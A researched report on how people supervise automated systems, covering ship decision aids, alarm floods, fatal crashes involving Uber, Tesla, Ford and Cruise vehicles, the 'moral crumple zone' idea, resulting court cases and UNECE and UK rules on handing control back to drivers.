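Some newer results are more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. In his thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, van de Merwe reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and he recommends giving operators insight into such a system's reasoning. Navigators had helped him decide what to show, which may be one reason the displays did not add to workload.

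People can also learn how a system reaches its recommendations before they use it. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, asked people to avoid collisions in a simplified ship simulation with an imperfect decision aid. Participants whose instructions explained which features of the situation the aid took into account followed its recommendations more often and performed better. Such instructions take up no space on the screen and need no attention during the task, though people may forget them.

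*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) studied a decision aid for controlling uncrewed vehicles. People used the aid more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose the level of transparency worked no better than fixing it. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time and perceived workload, but feedback intended to correct people's level of trust did not improve their accuracy.

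These results weaken the idea that more information always means more work. If an aid shows its reasoning on the screen, a person may not have to reconstruct it. But judging one piece of advice at a time is much easier than supervising a power station where several things have gone wrong, so the results may not apply in an emergency.

### How more information can hurt

An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can deal with them. It often starts with a single failure. If a pump stops, the flow, pressure and temperature may all go beyond their limits, and each sets off an alarm. Every alarm is correct, but the operator has to work out which one points to the cause. Reading the 100 or more alarms at Three Mile Island at five seconds each would have taken over eight minutes, and the crew had already cut the injection by then.

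Even a single useful display divides attention, because drivers who look at an uncertainty display are not looking at the road. An operator responsible for several machines has the same problem on a larger scale. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite an experiment in which remote operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one. Whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected how well they took over, and not having decision support made the problem worse. Information can therefore help an overloaded operator if it makes the situation easier to understand.

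Explanations can also make people more willing to accept wrong advice, including from AI advisers. Suppose an aid is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a person working alone is right in 70. If the person follows the aid in a random half of the cases, they will be right in about 80. If an explanation persuades them to follow it every time, their score will improve to 90, but they will follow all ten of the aid's errors instead of about five.

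In Pharmer and colleagues' study, compliance and performance rose together, but that does not show whether people also followed more of the aid's errors. To find out, researchers need to report separately how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice. According to the FAA standard, higher trust is not always better, because people may overlook the automation's errors. An explanation that merely sounds sensible is just as convincing when the advice is wrong, so explanations are most useful when they give the person something to check, such as which ships the aid has taken into account.

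### Fewer, better-ordered and earlier warnings

Engineers can reduce alarm floods by suppressing alarms that add no information. A low-flow alarm, for example, is pointless if an operator has just switched off the pump. The FAA standard suggests that some cockpit systems might hold back interruptions during take-off and landing, because an interruption at a critical moment can delay a pilot's response to a malfunction.

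Suppressing alarms works only if the designer correctly predicts when they will be useless. On flight 447, a rule meant to prevent false alarms silenced the stall warning while the plane was stalling.

Ranking alarms by urgency is less drastic, since the minor ones remain available. The ranking should reflect how serious the consequences are and how soon the operator must act, but it also depends on what the designer foresaw. At Three Mile Island, the alarm for high water in the sump was a clue to the leak, but a designer who saw high water there as a drainage problem might have ranked the alarm near the bottom.

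A display of trends can warn people before a system reaches a limit. On China Airlines flight 006, showing how much the autopilot was correcting for uneven thrust could have given the crew time to find the failing engine. For ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) recommends showing on the chart how close another vessel will come and how long it will take to reach that point. But a prediction can mislead if its data are wrong, as the speed arrow on flight 447 probably did.

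Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares also propose a display that estimates the operator's workload and adjusts what it explains and when. They based it on a review of 100 studies, in which operators' unsafe actions were concentrated around handovers and emergencies. The display could spare a busy operator unnecessary detail, but its automatic changes may also confuse people, as an autopilot can when it changes mode by itself. Kunze and colleagues suggest saving attention more simply, by showing the automation's uncertainty where people can notice it from the corner of their eye.

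Another option is to build the information into the controls. Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Buttons Back*, describe switches that move when the automation changes a setting, and buttons that resist when pressing them would be unsafe. A switch like this shows the system's state where a person would change it. Early prototypes exist, but no experiment has shown that people perform better with them. Norman's case of the leaking fuel tank is a reason for caution, because the crew were slow to notice that the control wheel was turning.

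Sometimes no display can help quickly enough. Christensen and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may need more than 20 seconds to take over a highly automated inland vessel, and possibly minutes on a merchant ship. Their system therefore acts while the operator prepares to take over. An AI model that interprets images chooses one cautious manoeuvre from a set already checked for safety, or keeps the vessel where it is, and gives a brief reason. The operator can override it immediately.

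In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the system chose better manoeuvres than rules based only on geometry, and it kept the vessel further from fires. A trial on the water confirmed that the alert, the manoeuvre and the handover worked in sequence. These results concern the vessel's behaviour more than the operator's performance, but if the vessel can stay safe for a minute, the operator has time to read the explanation.

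## What information was missing in crashes of automated cars, and who was blamed?

An automated ship may be able to keep itself safe for a minute while its operator prepares to take over, but the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, got an alarm only 0.2 seconds before the car hit and killed a woman crossing the road in March 2018. The car's sensors had first detected her more than five seconds before the crash. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

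The NTSB investigated this crash and several fatal ones involving cars on sale to the public, including two Teslas and two Fords. In all five, it concluded that the person in the driver's seat was not paying proper attention. The automation also failed each time to deal with an obstacle in its path.

### Tempe: an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on mapped routes. The operator had to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and take over in an emergency. On the evening of 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when a pedestrian pushing a bicycle crossed ahead of it, away from any crosswalk. The table is based on the car's data, as reported in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving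 System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Prediction or response | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary, not in the car's path | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and other | Stationary, or moving along the next lane | None |
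| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | None |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses braking for one second | None |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | System plans a gradual slowdown | Alarm |
| 0.02 | | Operator turns the wheel, which switches the system off | |

Whenever the system reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so each change erased its record of the pedestrian's movement. It treated objects it classified as "other" as stationary. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had occasionally met pedestrians doing so.

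Uber had built in the one-second delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system would confirm the hazard or the operator would take over, but the car gave the operator no alert when the delay began.

By the end of the delay, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it sounded an alarm instead. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, even the fastest group of drivers took 0.69 seconds on average to respond to a takeover request, so an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to help.

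An alarm at the start of the delay would have added only a second of warning, and the car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop. Before the delay, the system had not predicted a collision, so it had no definite danger to report, but it could have shown that it kept reclassifying something beside its lane. A display of that uncertainty, like the heartbeat that Kunze and colleagues tested, might have made an operator look up sooner.

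The Volvo had collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. In those simulations, the car's systems would have warned a driver 2.5 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 cases and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a British research centre reached a similar conclusion on a test track.

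The operator was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. This margin is small, since drivers in experiments took 2.72 seconds on average to take over, although someone already watching the road should need less.

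Uber had made such inattention more likely and harder to catch. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras pointing at the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Twenty-three minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

The NTSB named the Uber operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Complacency is often hard to establish after an accident, but here the investigators had a recording of where the operator was looking.

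After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's safety systems switched on, changed its own system to keep an object's path when reclassifying it, and phased out the delay. It also restored the second operator and installed a camera that raised an alert when the operator looked away for several seconds. The gaps in Tempe were all omissions, and the investigators described engineers and managers who had not planned for a foreseeable failure rather than people who hid one.

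### Tesla's Autopilot at Williston and Mountain View

Uber's operator was an employee testing an unfinished system, but Tesla sold Autopilot to ordinary drivers. Autopilot only partly automates driving, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S travelling on Autopilot at 74 mph (119 km/h). The car went under the trailer without braking, and its driver died. According to the NTSB's 2017 report, Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a lorry crossing the car's path. The emergency braking did not respond either, because it was designed to prevent collisions with the rear of a vehicle ahead.

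The car monitored the driver's attention by detecting whether he applied force to the steering wheel. Autopilot steered for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds. It warned him several times, and each time he touched the wheel briefly and Autopilot stayed on.

On 23 March 2018, five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was approaching a left exit on a motorway in Mountain View, California. It steered into the area between the exit lane and the main lanes, probably because it followed the wrong lane markings. It had been travelling behind a slower vehicle, and with nothing ahead of it now, it accelerated towards the speed the driver had set. It hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h), and the driver died. The collision warning did not sound. The driver had been playing a game on his phone, and the car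 had not detected his hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash.

The driver had more information than most drivers would. He had told his family that the car had steered towards the same barrier on earlier trips, but he still did not keep watching for the fault.

Tesla gave drivers mixed messages about how much to expect from its cars. In the owner's manual, it told them to stay attentive and to use automatic steering only on limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere, including on the road at Williston, which had junctions. The name "Autopilot" suggests that the car can do more than the manual says, at least to people who don't know how much work pilots do. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, describing the steering feature in 2015 as "almost to the point where you can take your hands off", though he added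 that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel.

The NTSB blamed both crashes partly on the drivers' overreliance on the automation. At Williston, it also faulted the lorry driver for failing to give way and said Autopilot's design had let the car's driver disengage for long periods. At Mountain View, it listed the system's steering error as part of the probable cause and Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor. In 2017, it had already recommended that manufacturers stop drivers from using such systems outside the conditions they were designed for, a warning that later mattered in a Florida court case.

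### What Ford's cameras missed

Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways and uses a camera to check where they are looking. This should test attention better than measuring force on the wheel, but the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which it was not good enough.

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph (120 km/h). Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for cars and make the car brake unnecessarily. Uber had suppressed braking for much the same reason.

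In the manual, Ford warned that its cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not state that the cruise control ignored stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The separate emergency braking could in principle respond to stationary vehicles at any speed, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect this to work at motorway speed at night. A driver who had read the whole manual could therefore still have expected the car to slow down.

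The omission may not have changed what this driver did. The NTSB found evidence that he understood the system's functions and limits, and concluded that he relied on it too much anyway. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to alert him after he had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. Over the last half-minute he had looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in total and received two alerts. An alert could bring his eyes back to the road, but the system did not measure whether he then looked long enough to see that the Honda was not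 moving.

A week later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars at about 72 mph (116 km/h) in a roadworks zone with a 45 mph limit, and both of their drivers died. The Ford's driver was impaired by alcohol and probably using her phone. The camera recorded her looking ahead, with an object in her hand near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone, the system consistently recorded that he was looking through the windscreen.

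Information was also missing after the crashes. The San Antonio car had a part that should have saved images of the road and the status of the collision warning, but it recorded nothing, possibly because it lost power. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an internet forum that Ford staff monitored. US rules do not require cars to record how partial automation behaves in a crash, although the NTSB has asked for this since 2017. Since 2022, the European Union has required new models to record the activity of their safety systems.

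The Board wants Ford to detect drivers' repeated short distractions, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. This doesn't contradict the Board's criticism, which was about what Ford designed the system to do.

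### Cruise's account to regulators

Regulators, too, depend on what a company tells them about its automation. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its system then wrongly classified the impact as a side collision and carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre, pulling over with the woman trapped underneath. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), and she was seriously injured.

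Cruise employees met federal and Californian officials the next day. They already knew about the dragging but did not mention it, relying on a video to show it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead anyone. It also found that Cruise's leaders had been preoccupied with correcting reports that blamed their car for the initial collision.

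Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), described the crash but left out the dragging. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 in return for a deferred prosecution. That admission is much stronger evidence of concealment than Cruise's silence in the meetings, which could have been an omission.

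The missing fact, that the car had dragged the pedestrian, was important because an attentive human driver might also have hit her when she was thrown in front of the car, but would have been unlikely to drive on with her underneath it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, after officials learned about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

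### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had only limited control over it. Whether or not anyone intends it, this blame protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest human operator.

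Elish presents Three Mile Island as an early example. Within two weeks of the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press article on the regulator's findings also led with the operators and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. She argues that this coverage hid the role of the panel designers, plant managers and regulators whose decisions had set the conditions in which the operators worked.

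She also quotes the President's Commission, which wrote that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been minor "except for human failures". The quotation supports her point less clearly than it seems to, because the Commission said that by people-related problems it meant more than the shortcomings of individuals. It also applied the phrase to the manufacturer, the utility and the regulator.

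Her analysis of Air France flight 447 deals with regulation as well as press coverage. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for an aircraft, however much of the flight the automation controls. Certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, and doesn't cover how well the two work together. If a bad handover causes a crash, the autopilot still counts as having worked correctly if it gave the pilot that time, and only the pilot can be found to have failed.

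Elish does not claim that the pilots or operators made no mistakes, or that every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error made it indicate that it had not delivered a dose when it had. The technicians could not have known this, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. She expects blame to fall on operators mainly when an accident attracts immediate publicity and the operator was visibly involved.

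Her evidence is a few well-chosen accidents and headlines. She did not count how often the press blamed operators across a larger set of accidents, so her paper shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

People outside the vehicle may also take the blame. Elish notes that Google attributed nearly all of its self-driving cars' early accidents to other drivers, many of whom had hit the cars from behind. She suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than those drivers expected. Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, 25 times from behind. We can't tell from these numbers whether the automation's driving style contributed, since ordinary cars also get hit from behind.

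### What happened in the courts

Elish wrote about public blame rather than legal liability, so court decisions are an indirect test of her idea. The Tempe case fits it best. The day after the crash, a newspaper reported that the local police chief's preliminary view was that Uber was probably not at fault, and that the chief had not ruled out charges against the operator. In 2019 prosecutors said they saw no basis for charging the company. In 2020, after the NTSB had published its criticism of Uber, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber settled privately with some of the victim's relatives.

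A Florida jury treated a manufacturer very differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

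In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Tesla owed $43 million of the $129 million in compensation and that the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla designed Autopilot for motorways but chose not to stop people from using it elsewhere. The NTSB had identified this weakness two years before the Key Largo crash, after an earlier crash in Williston.

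The plaintiffs also accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which their own expert had recovered. Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the evidence was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, then asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's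 *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

The Florida verdict and the May 2026 conviction of Airbus and Air France are evidence against a strong version of Elish's idea, in which the operator shields the company from blame. The Florida jury assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla but still ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. However, the courts held the three companies responsible only after years of litigation, while the operator in Tempe faced suspicion within days. All three companies have appealed.

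A jury in a civil damages case can divide responsibility by percentage, while a prosecutor has to decide whether to charge each person or company with a crime. It is usually easier to prove that one driver looked at a phone than that a company's many design decisions amounted to a crime. This could explain why the driver in the Tempe crash was charged and Uber was not, even if nobody wanted to protect the company.

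### Drivers who ignore clear duties

Tesla's supporters argue that courts should not excuse a driver who knew what to do and didn't do it. After the verdict, Tesla said McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day. He had also kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, which filed a brief supporting Tesla, objects to punishing the company when the jury found the driver primarily responsible.

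The argument is sound as far as McGee's own responsibility goes. He didn't need to understand how Autopilot worked to know that he shouldn't search the floor for a phone at 62 mph. The Tempe operator could have braked at any time, and Uber's policy banned phone use. Elish's definition requires limited control over the system, which fits these two people less well than the operators at Three Mile Island, who followed their training and got the wrong result. Excusing such drivers would also give others less reason to pay attention.

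The companies may still have been at fault. Punitive damages depend on what the company did, so the driver's larger share of responsibility does not rule them out. The foundation recognises this and argues separately that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The Chamber of Commerce objects instead that the verdict would oblige manufacturers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. But if a whole industry sells the same weak safeguard, comparing one company with its competitors won't show that the safeguard is weak.

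A driver's duty to watch an automated car can be clear, yet many drivers will fail to perform it. Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people are bad at watching a machine that seldom fails, and the NTSB called them "very poor at this task". A company that relies on drivers to keep watch can collect data on how often they fail and change the design, while an individual driver can only try harder. Both can therefore be responsible for the same crash, the driver for looking away and the company for building a system that was safe only if no driver looked away.

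How much blame each party deserves varies with the case. The driver in Philadelphia had been drinking and was travelling 27 mph over the limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case had no trial date. Few people would call her a scapegoat, even though a better camera might have detected her looking at her phone.

Of all these drivers, the one in San Antonio had the least reason to think he was doing anything dangerous. He was sober and following directions on a screen that Ford had put in the car. None of his last three glances at it lasted more than two seconds, the longest glance that such a screen should require under NHTSA's guidelines. The manual didn't mention that, at his speed, the cruise control would not respond to a stationary car, and the system checking his attention had found nothing wrong. He still had a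 duty to watch the road, and the NTSB found that he had enough time to see the Honda.

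## Should a car be allowed to hand control back to a person?

The driver in San Antonio had to watch over a car that seldom required him to act. Carmakers and regulators have three main answers to this problem. They can keep drivers watching and check that they do, or let drivers look away but give them a timed request to take over. Or they can remove the handover and have the car bring itself to a safe stop whenever it cannot continue.

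Many countries approve new car models using regulations from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Regulation 171 covers partial automation, and Regulation 157 covers conditional automation on motorways. A broader regulation, which also covers driverless cars, is due to take effect in 2027.

### Keep the driver watching

Partial automation is the easiest of the three to build, because the driver deals with whatever the car cannot recognise. Ford and Tesla sell it. Bocharov (2021) lists what the industry wanted regulators to allow next, including hands-free driving and manoeuvres the car starts itself. According to UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely the better it works, which is the drawback Bainbridge described.

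The regulation therefore requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. The table shows how soon the car must respond to a driver who keeps looking away.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more forcefully, with sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control immediately |
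| 18 seconds | Started to bring itself to a stop |

At 130 km/h, the car could travel 180 metres before the first warning and 650 metres before it began to stop. Manufacturers may make it respond sooner.

The 2024 text also requires a warning when the driver's hands have been off the wheel for 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is looking at the road. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an April 2026 proposal to let cars withhold this warning on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, which would make them depend more on the camera.

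In San Antonio, a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the Ford's count. Regulation 171 also sets 0.2 seconds as the shortest glance that can qualify as renewed attention. However, it requires the glance to be long enough for the situation, and it requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances away. Manufacturers choose the method, so much depends on how strictly the approval authority judges it.

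UNECE acknowledges that these systems cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about the road. Some drivers in Victor's test-track experiment hit an obstacle they were looking at. Monitoring alone could not have prevented this, even in a car that met every time limit in the table.

### Let the driver look away

Conditional automation is based on the idea that if people cannot supervise a car reliably, they should not have to. The driver can do other things, and the carmaker can still rely on them to take over when the car reaches roadworks or bad weather.

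UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows a car to hand control back to a person on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The first version, which took effect in January 2021, set a speed limit of 60 km/h, and UNECE later raised it to 130 km/h. The United Nations lists 57 parties to the regulation.

The car must make a takeover request in these situations:

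- **A planned event, such as a motorway exit.** The request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does not respond.
- **An unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings.** The request must come as soon as the car detects it.
- **A failure that stops the system from meeting the regulation.** The request must be immediate.
- **A driver who may be unable to take over.** Leaving the seat for more than a second or unfastening the seat belt triggers a request.

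To detect a sleeping driver, the car checks whether the driver has shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the previous 30 seconds. If not, it warns the driver at once. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must make a takeover request.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and stops any entertainment on its own screens |
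| By 4 seconds | Makes the warning stronger and adds vibration if it had none |
| Until at least 10 seconds | Keeps driving, and may slow down |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights and a more urgent signal |
| End of the manoeuvre | Comes to a standstill and switches the system off until the driver restarts the car |

A driver can take over at any point in this sequence. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for instance by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is better than checking only for hands on the wheel, although it can't show what the driver has understood. After the handover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, which could help because drivers' steering took about 40 seconds to settle in Merat's experiment.

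Some dangers leave no time for this. After a severe failure, the car may start the minimal risk manoeuvre immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake, or swerve if appropriate, without waiting for the driver.

### Is ten seconds enough?

Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in experiments, but some drivers took more than ten seconds when nothing was urgent. They would not necessarily crash, because the car would then brake and they could still take over while it slowed. Braking from 130 km/h to a stop takes another nine seconds at 4 m/s², the most the car should normally use in the manoeuvre. A driver who needed 15 seconds would take control of a car that was already braking in motorway traffic, which is unpleasant but gives them a chance to avoid a crash.

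The car could not give ten seconds' warning of a sudden obstacle. A car approved for 130 km/h must detect obstacles at least 150 metres ahead, a distance it covers in about four seconds. UNECE based this range on the car's own braking, since stopping at 5 m/s² takes about 130 metres. The driver's reaction time therefore does not matter in such an emergency, which is the strongest argument for allowing a handover under Regulation 157. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber relied on the operator whenever avoiding a collision would take harder braking than the company allowed its system to use.

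The final stop is a weaker point. The car should stop in the safest place available, but if it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own. Its minimal risk manoeuvre could therefore create the kind of obstacle that another car's automation does not respond to, like the stationary Honda in San Antonio.

The driver may also not learn why the car is requesting a handover. The car's data recorder must store the reason for each request, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver. The driver must see a signal if the system has failed, but any text explaining the request is optional. The displays on flight 447 also didn't give the reason for the handover. A driver can see roadworks by looking up, and a long message would waste time. But if the car said a short phrase such as "lane closed ahead", the driver would know where to look first.

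Another gap in the regulation is that it requires the car to stop a film on its own screen but not on a phone. Handheld devices slowed takeovers in the experiments.

### Why carmakers have launched and withdrawn these cars

Honda was first to offer conditional automation, leasing 100 Legend saloons in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022 and later brought it to California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024. Both German systems at first worked only up to 60 km/h, so they were mainly useful in traffic jams. Mercedes raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h in 2025.

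In January 2026, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive to build. Reuters had reported in August 2025 that Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, had shelved a similar system because of its cost, technical difficulties and doubts about demand.

These reasons are commercial, so the withdrawals are not evidence that drivers failed to take over. But part of the cost comes from safety, because a car that must keep driving for at least ten seconds after most failures needs backup sensors, brakes and steering. The carmaker pays for much of what a driverless car needs, while the customer can look away only on some roads at some speeds. Partial automation costs less and works in more places, so the market may favour it even though drivers must constantly monitor the car, which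 people do poorly.

### Who is responsible during a handover?

If a car crashes eight seconds after a takeover request, the driver could easily end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to prevent this. It calls the person who could take control the "user-in-charge". While an authorised self-driving feature is on, prosecutors cannot charge that person for how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. The company behind the authorisation answers to the regulator instead.

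After the car issues a transition demand, the Act's term for a takeover request, the immunity continues until the user takes control or a set period runs out. To get authorisation, a company must show that users can perceive the demand and will have enough time to prepare. The car must also drive safely in the meantime and respond safely if nobody takes over. A demand as late as the alarm in Tempe could not meet these conditions.

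The Act does not set how many seconds the handover period must last. Whatever period regulators accept, drivers become responsible as soon as they take the wheel, even though experiments suggest they may not regain full control until much later. A court could consider this delay when judging how carefully a person drove, but the Act gives no general grace period.

The government planned to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. Britain already has a list of self-driving vehicles under an earlier law. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, cars approved under Regulation 157 for use in the UK should qualify for the list, although officials decide case by case.

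### Remove the handover

Google tested a motorway system on its own employees in 2013 and filmed them putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the successor to Google's project, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening. The company dropped the system and concentrated on cars that never need a driver.

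Following the same logic, the European Union states in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles that systems for monitoring a driver's availability should not apply to these vehicles.

A driverless car needs a minimal risk manoeuvre that is right almost every time, because nobody on board can correct it. Cruise's taxi was carrying out such a manoeuvre when it dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco.

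Driverless services also still use people, who work remotely. Waymo explained in 2024 that its taxis can send a question to a remote worker when it is unclear how to proceed. The worker sees the view from the car's cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. The worker can answer the question or suggest a path, for example around a closed lane, but doesn't steer or brake. The car's software can accept or reject the suggestion.

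In January 2024 a Waymo car drove through a red light after a remote worker gave it the wrong instruction, Forbes reported that March. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell but did not hit the car. The car had handed over only one decision, but the worker still needed to know the colour of the light and was not at the junction.

Remote staff can also receive too many requests at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights, by the company's count. Some sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that they could go, and the backlog left cars waiting and added to the congestion. As in an alarm flood, a single failure produced many requests at the same time. The risk will grow as fleets expand. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 driverless taxis in China and the United States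 in 2025 and forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

### The new UN rules and the United States

UNECE's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements and a shared method for checking that vehicles meet them. Countries voted on identical rules under two treaties.

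Countries in the 1958 treaty accept cars that another member has approved. The new rules will become UN Regulation 185 for these countries, but are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A UNECE official told reporters he expects it to take effect in January 2027.

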